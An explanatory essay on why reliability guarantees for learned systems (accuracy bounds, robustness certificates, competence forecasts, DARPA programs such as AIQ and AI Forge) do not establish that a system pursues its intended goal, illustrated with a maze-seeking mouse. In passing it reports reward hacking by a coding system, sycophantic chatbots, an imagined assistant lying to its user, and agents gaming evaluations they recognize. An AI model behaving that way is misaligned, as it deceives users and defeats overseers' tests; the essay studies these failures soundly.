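# Reliability guarantees and alignment guarantees for learned systems

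## Failures of ability and failures of goal

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on data or experience instead of from rules a programmer wrote. A guarantee about such a system is a statement that a named property holds over a named set of situations, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. A reliability guarantee concerns how well or how consistently the system performs a measured task, such as how often an image classifier is right or how far a drone strays from its course. An alignment guarantee concerns whether the system uses its abilities for the goal its operators intend. Defense research programs have funded work on reliability guarantees. Whether the results are also progress on alignment depends on whether a system that fails in unfamiliar situations loses its ability or keeps it and uses it for the wrong purpose.

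### How a system gets a policy

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, so the network learns its task without hand-written instructions (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

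What counts as a mistake depends on the kind of training. In supervised learning, the algorithm compares each output with a correct answer and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In both cases, the designers control how behaviour is scored and in which situations, but they do not write the policy. No part of the network is set aside for a goal, and the network need not contain a copy of the reward function that shaped it.

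*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes training as selecting among possible settings of a network's weights, each scored on its performance on the training data. Two settings may score equally well on that data but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces then depends on chance, such as the network's random starting weights, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training method to reach some solutions more readily than others.

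### The mouse and the cheese

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese and earns a reward for reaching it. Each training maze has a different layout, but the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. (In an earlier version, from the 2021 paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, the cheese was always in the upper right.) The intended goal is to reach the cheese, but the mouse may instead learn to go to the corner. Both goals lead to the same behavior in almost every training maze.

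"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training but not everywhere. When the cheese is in the corner, the mouse's behaviour doesn't reveal which goal it has, because every best route to the corner is also a best route to the cheese. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is a distinguishing situation if pursuing the proxy goal there gives a worse result under the intended goal. Only the result under the intended goal counts. If the only path to the corner passes over the cheese, a corner-seeking mouse collects the cheese anyway, so training in that maze gives it no reason to change.

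A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Some shifts are harmless. For example, a corner-seeking mouse would still appear to perform perfectly in mazes with new wall layouts if the cheese stayed in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe harmful shifts with two proportions, the share of distinguishing mazes in training and the larger share in use. The risk of learning the wrong goal is greatest when the first share is close to zero, and the resulting harm is greatest when the second is close to one.

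### The four parts of a guarantee

Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes, and that the mouse has learned to go to the corner every time. Testers draw 10,000 fresh mazes from the same generator. The mouse misses the cheese in about ten of them. The testers can now offer a very respectable guarantee:

- Property: the mouse reaches the cheese at least 99% of the time.
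- Set of situations: mazes from this generator.
- Confidence: a mouse that really missed more than one time in a hundred would do this well with a probability far below one in a billion billion.
- Assumptions: the test mazes were independent draws, and the mouse in use is the mouse they tested.

The whole guarantee is true, but it is also true of a mouse that goes to the cheese. Another million test mazes would improve the confidence, and an audit of the test software would strengthen the assumptions, but neither would show which mouse the testers have. To learn that, they must change the first part of the guarantee by choosing a different property, such as "goes to the cheese wherever it lies", or the second part by choosing a different set of situations, such as mazes with the cheese in any square. The two changes are nearly equivalent as long as the evidence is behaviour, because the new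 property adds something only in mazes where the goals require different routes.

A careful tester would examine the ten failures and notice that the cheese was out of place in each, which the percentage alone does not show. But there were failures to examine only because the generator happened to move the cheese in some tests. If it had never done so, the corner-seeking mouse would have scored 100%.

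Systems engineers make a related distinction. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that scientists and policymakers from 13 countries discussed in May 2026, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Verification supplies reasons or guarantees that a system meets its specification. The corner-seeking mouse passes verification against the bulleted specification above. That specification left out the mazes that matter, and only validation could have caught the omission.

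### Telling the two failures apart

In a capability failure, the system does nothing competent in a new situation. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues produced both in a single agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles, losing reward throughout. Langosco and colleagues' conference slides describe another capability failure, which they caused by changing just the contrast of the images an agent received.

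A score alone does not separate the cases. One such score, central to the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, is regret: how far a policy's result falls short of the best achievable result, measured by the intended goal. For a policy π in a maze θ,

regret(π, θ) = max over all policies π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Regret is fairer than raw reward because some mazes are simply hard. If the cheese is a long way off, even the best mouse earns little, and the subtraction removes what is the maze's fault.

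A mouse in a maze is 20 steps from the cheese and 30 steps from the corner, which is in another direction. If a reward of 1 shrinks by 1% with every step, the best possible result is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, for the cheese and 0.99^30, or about 0.74, for the corner.

| What the mouse does | Regret (intended goal: cheese) | Shortfall by the proxy goal (corner) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the cheese and stays | 0 | 0.74 |
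| Goes straight to the corner | 0.82 | 0 |
| Gets stuck against a wall | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The last two mice have the same regret. The corner-seeking mouse differs in having a zero in the other column, which means it is doing very well at some goal.

The published definitions build on this idea. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path a system takes: it is steering towards some reward, or it is following a rule with no goal behind it. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the system earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second does. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. They count it as able if it needs only a little extra tuning to do so, compared with learning from scratch. The corner-seeking mouse should need only a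 few mazes with the cheese moved, while the stuck mouse may need to learn about walls again.

Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal, let alone have a desire. This is prudent because *The Singapore Consensus* says scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have. It adds that, in practice, alignment research works on behaviour.

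Behaviour alone does not determine whether a failure is one of ability or of goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a policy as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns goals into actions. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. A mouse that runs to the corner may be a good planner that seeks the corner, a perfectly perverse planner that hates the corner and always does the opposite of what would serve its goal, or a mouse with no goal whose planner returns the same route regardless. All three explanations fit every run in every maze. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because some of the absurd ones are among the simplest. An observer also needs assumptions about what planning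 looks like.

The distinction is still useful. Nobody watching the anti-expert experiment thinks the agent is trying and failing to find the correct order, and the retraining test provides evidence that passive observation cannot. But a guarantee about a system's goal will include an assumption about the system's competence in the fourth part, and more observation of the same kind will not remove the need for that assumption.

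### Where the distinction came from

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the distinction to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 separated benign generalization failures, in which an agent fails to act capably in a novel situation, from malign ones, in which it acts capably towards an objective nobody intended. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) recast these as two axes and proposed measuring the robustness of a system's capabilities separately from the robustness of its alignment, while admitting that neither had an obvious measure yet. Engineers usually treat robustness as one quantity, how well a system keeps working outside its training conditions. With two axes, more robustness is not always better, because one might prefer a system that gets thoroughly confused in new situations to one that stays capable and pursues the wrong objective.

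Researchers took longer to agree on a name. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used the term "objective robustness failures". Shah and colleagues preferred "goal misgeneralization", which Langosco and colleagues adopted for the 2022 conference version of their paper. That version reports the first experiments designed to show the effect, including one in which a video-game agent ran past the coin it was supposed to collect.

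### A wrong objective and a wrongly learned goal

A system can also pursue the wrong thing because its developers asked for the wrong thing. This problem is older and better known, and researchers call it specification gaming or misspecification. *The Singapore Consensus* cites chatbots that learned to pander because their training rewarded answers users approved of, and a coding system that looked for weaknesses in how its work was scored and wrote "let's hack" before exploiting them.

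Shah and colleagues separate the two problems by distinguishing three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind. The design objective is what they wrote down, here the reward function. The revealed objective is whatever best describes the finished system's behaviour. A gap between the ideal and design objectives means the objective was written wrongly, which many authors call outer misalignment. A gap between the design and revealed objectives means the system learned the wrong goal, or inner misalignment.

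In the maze, a mouse that runs to the top-left corner instead of the cheese can have two causes. If the programmer rewarded reaching that corner, assuming the cheese is always there, the objective was wrong and the mouse learned it faithfully. If the programmer rewarded reaching the cheese, the mouse learned the wrong goal even though every reward in training was correct. Changing the reward function to reward cheese corrects the objective in the first case, but that alone doesn't ensure better behavior. If the cheese stays in the corner during training, the mouse may still learn to go to the corner, as in the second case. Fixing this requires different mazes or a different training method. A proof that the reward function expresses the intended goal would therefore be useful, but it would not be an alignment guarantee for the trained system.

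It can be hard to tell which gap a real system's failure reflects. Shah and colleagues leave one such case open. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have seen few harmful requests in training and learned "give an informative answer", which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers were instructed to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded informative answers even to harmful requests.

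### Why competence can make things worse

In the table above, the corner-seeking mouse and the stuck mouse do equally badly only because the worst outcome in the maze is missing the food. If there were traps on the way to the corner, the stuck mouse would do better. The sphere experiment is similar, because a wrong sphere reduces the agent's reward. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the agent that competently followed the anti-expert scored far below zero.

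Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent system causes accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states. Such a system may also resist correction. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book restaurant tables for a user, Alice. When Alice asks for a video call instead, the assistant talks her out of it with a false claim about vaccines. It uses the same skill that made it useful to override the person it works for. A reliability guarantee that ensures a system stays skilled in new situations, but not that it pursues the right goal there, can therefore increase the harm the system is able to do.

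This argument is about how severe failures are, not how often they happen. Accidents from incompetence can also be grave, in an aircraft or a hospital, and they may be much more common. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the balance between the two kinds of failure in language models released in 2025. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the part that recurs across attempts, and variance, the part that changes. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

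That is real evidence against assuming that every failure of a capable system has a purpose behind it, but weaker evidence that wrong goals are rare. Bias in this sense includes any repeated mistake, such as always picking the same wrong answer in chemistry, so it is a poor measure of how common wrong goals are. A system with a proxy goal also makes no errors until it meets a situation that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal. For example, if the corner-seeking mouse runs through a thousand mazes with the cheese in the corner, its bias and variance are both zero.

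## What defense programs have asked to have guaranteed

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds early-stage research for the US military. For each program, it publishes a solicitation that describes a problem and the results that would count as success, and universities and companies propose ways to achieve those results. The solicitations are a good record of what the agency wants guaranteed, in which situations and by what measure. Four programs that DARPA announced between 2017 and 2024 sought guarantees about the safety, accuracy or competence of learned systems. A fifth, AI Forge, made the goals of such systems an explicit research problem in June 2026.

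### Safety, resistance to attack and self-knowledge

DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017 for vehicles and other machines with learned parts, such as a car that brakes when a neural network recognizes an obstacle. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page calls the desired property continual assurance. Engineers show provisionally, at design time, that the machine is safe and works correctly, and they keep checking while it runs because the machine and its surroundings may change.

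Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for prospective bidders, used an autonomous ship as an example. The ship's builders would first argue that it obeys the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, then that it still obeys them when reinforcement learning guides it. They would make a case about the ship's task, trailing another vessel, only in the last phase, although a ship could obey every collision rule and still trail the wrong vessel.

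Neema's sample measures of success apply to the assurance methods rather than to the ship. By the end of the program, the methods should handle systems with four to six learned parts, and run-time monitoring should use no more than 10% of the system's resources. The number of physical trials, usually between 10,000 and 100,000, should fall by a factor of 1,000. An assurance case, which Neema defines as a chain of reasoning from given evidence to a claim, would combine the results. AI Forge returned to this idea nine years later.

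The property to be guaranteed in DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception* (GARD, February 2019) was accuracy under attack. Attackers make a system err by tampering with its inputs or its training data, for example by putting stickers on a street sign. The main measure compares three accuracies: N with no attack, P under attack with no defense, and M under attack with the new defense.

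defense figure of merit = (M − P) / (N − P)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image classifier is right 90% of the time, an attack cuts this to 10%, and a defense raises it to 86%. The defense has recovered 76 of the 80 lost percentage points, or 0.95 of the loss. DARPA wanted teams to exceed that fraction in the last phase. It also compared each new defense with an existing one. By the last phase, it wanted the new defense to recover more than three times as much accuracy for images and more than 100 times as much for sound and video. A factor of 100 is possible only if the existing defense recovers almost nothing, so DARPA presumably thought the defenses then available for sound and video were weak.

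The program covered a list of published attacks, which would grow as new ones appeared during its four years. DARPA put inventing new attacks out of scope for the research teams. Despite the program's name, a high score therefore meant that a defense had withstood published attacks. The solicitation also called for theory, including performance bounds for particular kinds of attack, and at least one team sought a strict guarantee. According to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, University of Maryland researchers planned to prove mathematically that certain attacks could not succeed. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate if it covers every change to an input below a stated size.

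Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), also from 2019, concerned what a system reports about its own ability. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) describes a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One reports that it can distinguish people from objects in these conditions with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts. Each report gives a property, the conditions in which it holds and a rough basis for confidence. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, DARPA would judge whether such reports were accurate, not how competent people thought the machine was.

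CAML's aims also went a little beyond performance. According to StratML's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, a transcription of those aims, DARPA wanted systems to summarize their behaviour as readable patterns, such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". An accurate rule for the corner-seeking mouse would be "IF in a maze, THEN go to the top-left corner", and any operator who read it would see the problem. But the mouse could also report its success rate accurately without mentioning the corner, and DARPA planned to score the accuracy of such reports of competence.

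### AI Quantified

AI Quantified (AIQ) is DARPA's most direct attempt at guarantees for large modern models. DARPA announced it in mid-2024 for generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. In DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), program manager Patrick Shafto objects that current evaluations quiz an AI system the way one would quiz a person. A system that answers a question correctly may answer differently when the question is reworded, so a good quiz score is weak evidence of how it will perform in the real world. "We want guarantees about generalization," Shafto concludes, "and math is required for that."

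DARPA's 2024 solicitation, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, describes a program to test the hypothesis that, with the right mathematics and better ways to measure and model AI systems, researchers can achieve "guaranteed quantification of AI capabilities". DARPA wants to know what a system can and cannot do, and when and why an ability appears. It divides these questions into three levels.

| Level | What researchers try to predict | How DARPA planned to check |
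|---|---|---|
| Specific problems | A model's results on problems held back from the analysis | The prediction should be within 5% of the test value |
| Classes of problems | A model's responses across a range of related problems | How many responses researchers predict correctly, and how briefly |
| Natural classes | Which model suits a given class of problems | Whether the chosen model performs best |

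At the level of specific problems, DARPA suggests leave-k-out cross-validation. Researchers set aside k problems, fit their method to the model's results on the rest, and predict its results on the k problems. If the model gets 80% of those right, a prediction within 5% of that score is between 76% and 84%. DARPA also suggests mathematical tools such as Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If a rewording changes the input only slightly, such a limit would keep the output from changing much.

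A class of problems requires predictions across a region of related tasks, which DARPA describes by ability, problem type and subject. Researchers may try to infer the hidden skills that several tasks share, or work out how skills combine. For example, a model that can read tables and add numbers may not be able to total a column.

For natural classes, researchers instead start with a class of problems and ask which model would be best at solving them. DARPA's example is whether Llama, Meta's open language model, or Microsoft's smaller Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning. Some of the suggested methods analyze a network's design before training, which could help engineers choose a design for a given use.

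DARPA does not allow any organization to both make the predictions and check them. Mathematicians derive results about generalization, and separate evaluation teams test these at scale on open models. This is a sensible precaution, but the 5% target is a margin of error that evaluators check by experiment, so a method could meet it on every benchmark in the program and fail on the next one. Any guarantee would have to come from the theorem behind the prediction and would depend on that theorem's assumptions.

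Shafto reviewed the program in a keynote on 10 July 2026 at *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026), a workshop that Hu, Bottman and colleagues organized at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Shafto's abstract, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, describes a field with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". After one year of work, Shafto offers "promising avenues" towards guaranteed performance, which suggests that the program had not yet produced guarantees.

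Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) adds that the keynote covered using AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A proof in Lean establishes that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that a given model behaves as the theorem predicts. Kitware, a software company, tests the model's behavior with a tool called MAGNET. AIQ research still includes benchmark scores, and one award helped fund *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026), a November paper on predicting them.

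### A question AI Quantified does not ask

In the AIQ solicitation, DARPA asks how well a system performs, where its abilities end and how to predict both. It never asks which goal a system pursues. The solicitation uses the word "goal" only for the aims of the program and its research teams.

In the invented test where the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes, a cheese-seeking mouse scores 100% and a corner-seeking mouse about 99.9%. A prediction of 99% is within 5% of both scores, so AIQ could meet its target for specific problems without anyone learning whether the mouse seeks the cheese or the corner.

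AIQ's wider aim is more relevant, because DARPA also wants researchers to predict performance in scenarios that nobody has evaluated. A theory that correctly predicted a collapse in the corner-seeking mouse's score when the cheese moves would provide a valuable warning, even though a mouse that got stuck would show the same collapse. DARPA is also interested in why abilities fail to appear, and the answer could involve goals. But the mathematics it suggests, from scaling laws to the geometry of networks, does not address goals, and neither do its measures of success.

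Whether a chatbot will answer a reworded question correctly is a real problem, and people can make progress on it without settling what goals the chatbot is pursuing. But a guarantee of performance does not establish what those goals are.

### AI Forge and failures of intent

DARPA and the US National Science Foundation launched AI Forge on 1 June 2026, in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body for AI testing and standards. They published 15 research challenges for university teams, covering interpretability (making a system's behaviour and decisions understandable), control, and robustness against attackers. The challenges came out of discussions with leading AI companies and with chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announcement.

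DARPA's challenge report *AI Forge* defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". It classifies many AI failures as failures of intent, caused by goal misspecification or goal misgeneralization. It describes goal misgeneralization as a learned capability that works in training but "fails catastrophically" in a new situation.

Taken literally, that explanation fits the stuck mouse better than the corner-seeking one, whose capability works well. DARPA and its partners want models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. This would help the stuck mouse, but the corner-seeking mouse is well within its competence and so has no reason to stop. It would need to be unsure whether its operators want it in the corner, rather than whether it can get there. The challenge also includes a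 request for models that defer when their goals or constraints change, which leaves room for this kind of uncertainty.

The report addresses wrong goals more clearly in a challenge on sandboxes, which are environments that limit what an AI agent can do. It tells designers to assume that the agent may be untrustworthy, partly because its learned goals may diverge from what its operators intend. An interpretability challenge calls for ways to trace how agents form goals and plan, so that operators can find out why an agent took a particular series of actions.

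The report also warns that capable agents can game an evaluation once they learn that they are being tested. Researchers call a system's ability to recognize a test and act on that knowledge "evaluation awareness". Much performance prediction assumes that a system behaves in use as it does in similar tests, and evaluation awareness can make that assumption false. If an agent behaves well because it recognizes the test, holding back some of the test problems will not reveal how its behavior differs in use, since the agent can recognize those problems as tests too.

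The proposed response is more active testing. Evaluators would disrupt the environment partway through a task, change the benchmarks to stay ahead of the systems, and probe for deception and "goal drift". They would also estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures, which an average score can hide. These tests are better than a fixed benchmark at detecting wrong goals because a disruption may create a situation in which a system with the wrong goal behaves differently from one with the right goal, though none of them guarantees this.

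### Evidence and guarantees in AI Forge

AI Forge asks for evidence about the system's goal. New methods for steering models must come with tests and indicators that provide "verifiable evidence of the model's inherent adherence to operator intent". Evidence is verifiable if other people can check it, so a thousand successful test runs could qualify. A guarantee would also have to specify the situations in which the model adheres to its operators' intent and how confident they can be that it does. The report sets no threshold for either, and no numerical target comparable to GARD's 0.95 or AIQ's 5%.

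AI Forge wants evaluation results to feed into an assurance case, together with evidence from interpretability, monitoring and containment. An assurance case can amount to a guarantee if it states precisely enough what it claims, in which situations, with what confidence and under which assumptions. In a briefing for Assured Autonomy, Neema had asked researchers for formal ways to assess whether such a case is valid and how much confidence it deserves. AI Forge asks for a "robust" and "rigorous" case but doesn't specify how much confidence would be enough. Marge (2026), the program's manager, described six-month project cycles in the talk *Frontier AI for National Security*. Cycles that short probably suit new tests better than new theorems.

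The report comes closest to asking for guarantees where the agent's goal makes no difference. It asks how sandboxes can enforce verifiable limits while "guaranteeing containment", and calls for provably secure designs. Such a sandbox would hold a corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse equally well. But checking every action in advance could slow an agent too much, so the report lowers its stated aim from a guarantee to the strongest evidence of security possible given the need for speed. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme also seeks guarantees on the effects a system can have.

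Two challenges concerning attackers use similar language. One is to find methods to "verifiably bound" the influence of training data that an enemy may have corrupted. The other is to find provably secure rules for coordinating groups of agents, some of which an enemy may control. Either could produce a real guarantee, but a bound on the influence of corrupted data would not have helped with the mouse, because nobody tampered with its mazes and every reward it received was correct.

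GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, on the program's application site, lists the second set of challenges. This set has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth area, AI assurance. The list also gives the federal center's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. One assurance challenge, "Maintain Defensible Mission Assurance Over Time", is about how to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. This resembles the continual assurance that DARPA sought in 2017, but it covers AI in general rather than vehicles with learned parts.

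The steerability challenge is now titled "Verify Steerability as Objectives and Conditions Change". The new title suggests a useful test, in which operators change the objective and check whether the system follows it. If operators could direct the mouse to other objects, they would soon notice that it always ended up in the corner. Such a test would reveal more about a system's goal than any success measure in AIQ. But it would cover only the objectives that operators tried, and an agent that recognized the test could follow those objectives until the test ended.

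## What accuracy, robustness and competence bounds say about an agent with the wrong goal

Most of what the defense programs asked for falls into three families: accuracy bounds, which limit how often a system fails; robustness certificates; and competence bounds, which limit or estimate how well a system can do a task. Each rests on a formula with definite assumptions, so we can apply all three to a mouse that seeks the cheese and a mouse that seeks the top-left corner, and see where the numbers differ.

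### Accuracy from a run of passes

Suppose a mouse misses the cheese in an unknown fraction p of mazes. If testers draw n mazes independently, the mouse passes every test with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Ten thousand passes without a failure therefore establish, with 95% confidence, that the mouse fails in fewer than 0.0003 of mazes, or three in 10,000. The testers must have drawn the mazes from the same source that will supply them in use, and the developers must have finished training before the tests began. Nothing in the argument depends on how the policy works inside, so it applies to the largest neural network as easily as to a thermostat.

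If the cheese was in the corner in all 10,000 mazes, both mice pass every test and get the same bound of 0.0003. A tester who initially thought the two mice equally likely to be the one being tested should still think so afterward, because either mouse was certain to pass.

Mazes with the cheese outside the corner can expose a mouse with the wrong goal, but only if they are common enough. Let α be the share of such mazes, and q the share of them in which the mouse fails. If it never fails in the others, its overall failure rate is α × q, and the test bounds only that product. For the corner-seeking mouse, q is 1. When α is 1 in 1,000, this mouse has a chance of about 0.00005 of passing 10,000 tests, so the tests will almost certainly expose it. When α is 1 in 100,000, it passes them all about 90% of the time. Its bound of 0.0003 is then true, since its real failure rate is 0.00001, even though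 it fails in every maze where the cheese is outside the corner.

The bound also doesn't show whether failures are spread out or clustered. A failure rate of 0.0003 allows 300 failures in a million runs. A clumsy mouse's failures would be spread out, so an operator could plan for one every few thousand runs. The corner-seeking mouse's failures would be clustered in the runs where somebody had moved the cheese out of the corner.

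### The same mice in different mazes

Engineers know that a system will meet situations in use that differ from its tests, and learning theory has a bound for this. Ben-David and colleagues proved the standard version in 2010 for systems that choose between two labels. The mice fit if each maze has a single fork, where the mouse turns left or right, and the correct turn is the one that leads to the cheese. For any rule h in the set H of rules that the network can represent,

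error in use ≤ error in testing + D + λ.

D measures the divergence between the two sets of mazes. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree in testing and how often they disagree in use. The other term, λ, is the error of the best joint hypothesis, which is the lowest sum of error in testing and error in use that any single rule in H achieves.

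The proof uses the best joint rule, h*. In use, h can err only where h* errs or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher in use than in testing, and in testing they disagree only where one of them errs. Adding these bounds gives the formula.

If the cheese is at the corner's end of the fork in every test maze and at the other end in every maze in use, the corner-seeking mouse has an error of 0 in testing and 1 in use, so D and λ must add up to at least 1. Which of the two accounts for the failure depends on what the network can observe.

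| What the network receives | Error in testing | D | λ | Bound on error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls and cheese | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Walls only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A network that receives the cheese's position can represent both the cheese rule and the corner rule. "Go to the cheese" is right everywhere, so λ is 0. But the two rules never disagree in testing and always disagree in use, so D is 1. The resulting bound is an error of at most 100%, which is useless even for the cheese-seeking mouse, whose real error in use is 0.

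D depends only on disagreements between rules, so engineers can estimate it without knowing any correct answers. That makes it tempting to shrink D by hiding whatever features distinguish the test mazes from the mazes in use, which here means the position of the cheese. If that position is hidden and the walls follow the same pattern in both sets, D falls to 0 and everything the engineers can measure looks perfect.

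λ now accounts for the whole failure. For each layout of walls, the correct turn in use is the opposite of the correct turn in testing. A rule that depends only on the walls gets exactly one of the two right, so its errors in testing and in use add up to 1.

To calculate λ, engineers need correct answers for mazes encountered in use. If they had enough of those, they could measure the error in use directly and wouldn't need the bound. In practice they usually assume that λ is small because some rule should work well in both the test mazes and the mazes encountered in use. The test mazes can't support that assumption. If the operators had wanted the mouse in the corner all along, the walls, the test results and D would be the same, but λ would be 0 and the bound on the corner-seeking mouse's error would be low. So λ is 0 or 1 depending on which goal the operators intended, and measurements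 in the test mazes can't determine which.

### Certificates for a steady mouse

Randomized smoothing is a method of producing robustness certificates that works even for large networks. The engineer adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. The noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the result of the vote stays the same for every change to the input that is smaller than

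radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.33 and −2.33, so the radius is about 1.16. At that distance from the original picture, the leading answer and the runner-up could in the worst case each have a probability of 50%, so the result of the vote could change.

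The system in use must take the vote, and any tampering must stay within the radius. Engineers also have to estimate the two probabilities by sampling, and the 3/n rule applies here again. If 300 noisy copies all produce the same answer, p_A is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence.

Suppose each mouse receives a picture of the maze at every step and chooses a direction, and every view along its route has a radius of at least 1.16. An attacker who alters each picture by less than that can't change the first move, so the mouse reaches the same next position, and the same reasoning applies to every later move. Glare, stickers or sabotage within that limit therefore can't stop the cheese-seeking mouse from reaching the cheese or the corner-seeking mouse from reaching the corner. The formula compares a system's output only with its own output on a nearby input, not with the correct answer.

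Researchers often report certified accuracy instead, the share of test inputs for which the output is both certified and correct. Correctness is judged against the intended goal, but only on the test inputs. If the cheese is in the corner in all of them, the two mice again get the same score.

A larger certified radius can even be a bad sign. Suppose the picture has one pixel per square, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the cheese is a single bright pixel on a dark floor. Moving the cheese darkens one pixel and brightens another, a change of √2 (about 1.41), which a radius of 1.16 doesn't cover. If the mouse chose the same move on slightly more of the noisy copies, with probabilities of 0.9987 and 0.0013, the radius would be 1.5, and the certificate would prove that the mouse makes the same move wherever on the floor the cheese lies. At a fork where moving the cheese changes the correct turn,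 a corner-seeking mouse can have this certificate but a cheese-seeking mouse can't, so a buyer who chose the mouse with the larger radius would get the wrong one.

Then there is the argument, which Mikulik made with the two axes of robustness, that a more robust capability can make outcomes worse. Some invented numbers show when this happens. Glare stops a mouse in 40% of mazes, and a robust vision system would cure that. The cheese is worth 1, and it lies away from the corner, where a trap costs 10. A mouse that stops scores 0. The cure raises the cheese-seeking mouse's average from 0.6 to 1 and lowers the corner-seeking mouse's from −6 to −10. For operators who think the mouse has the wrong goal with probability w, the cure is worth

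0.4 × ((1 − w) − 10w),

which is positive only if w is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the trap cost only as much as the cheese is worth, the cure would pay until w reached 50%. The disagreement is therefore about two quantities, how likely the wrong goal is and how much damage its competent pursuit would do, and a robustness certificate provides neither.

Robustness also protects a system that already has the right goal. An attacker who can use a sticker to steer a cheese-seeking mouse into the trap doesn't need to corrupt its training. A robustness certificate that covers the sticker blocks this attack, which helps keep the system pursuing its operators' goal.

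### Forecasts of competence

Conformal prediction can put a guarantee on a system's estimate of its own performance. Suppose a mouse's software forecasts, before each run, how many steps the mouse will need to reach the cheese. Testers run 999 mazes, record by how many steps each run exceeded its forecast, and sort these overruns from smallest to largest. If the 900th overrun is four steps, they can guarantee with at least 90% probability that the mouse will reach the cheese in the next maze in at most four steps more than forecast. In general, for n test runs and a desired coverage c, they use the overrun of rank (n + 1) × c, rounded up.

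The guarantee assumes that the next maze is exchangeable with the 999 test mazes, which means that every ordering of the thousand was equally likely. The next overrun is then equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds even if the forecast is poor, but the margin would then be wider than four steps.

When the cheese is always in the corner, the cheese-seeking mouse and the corner-seeking mouse can get the same margin. Moving the cheese breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds for either mouse. The corner-seeking mouse will no longer reach the cheese, though the cheese-seeking mouse probably still will, roughly on time. A system that behaves differently when it recognizes a test would also break exchangeability.

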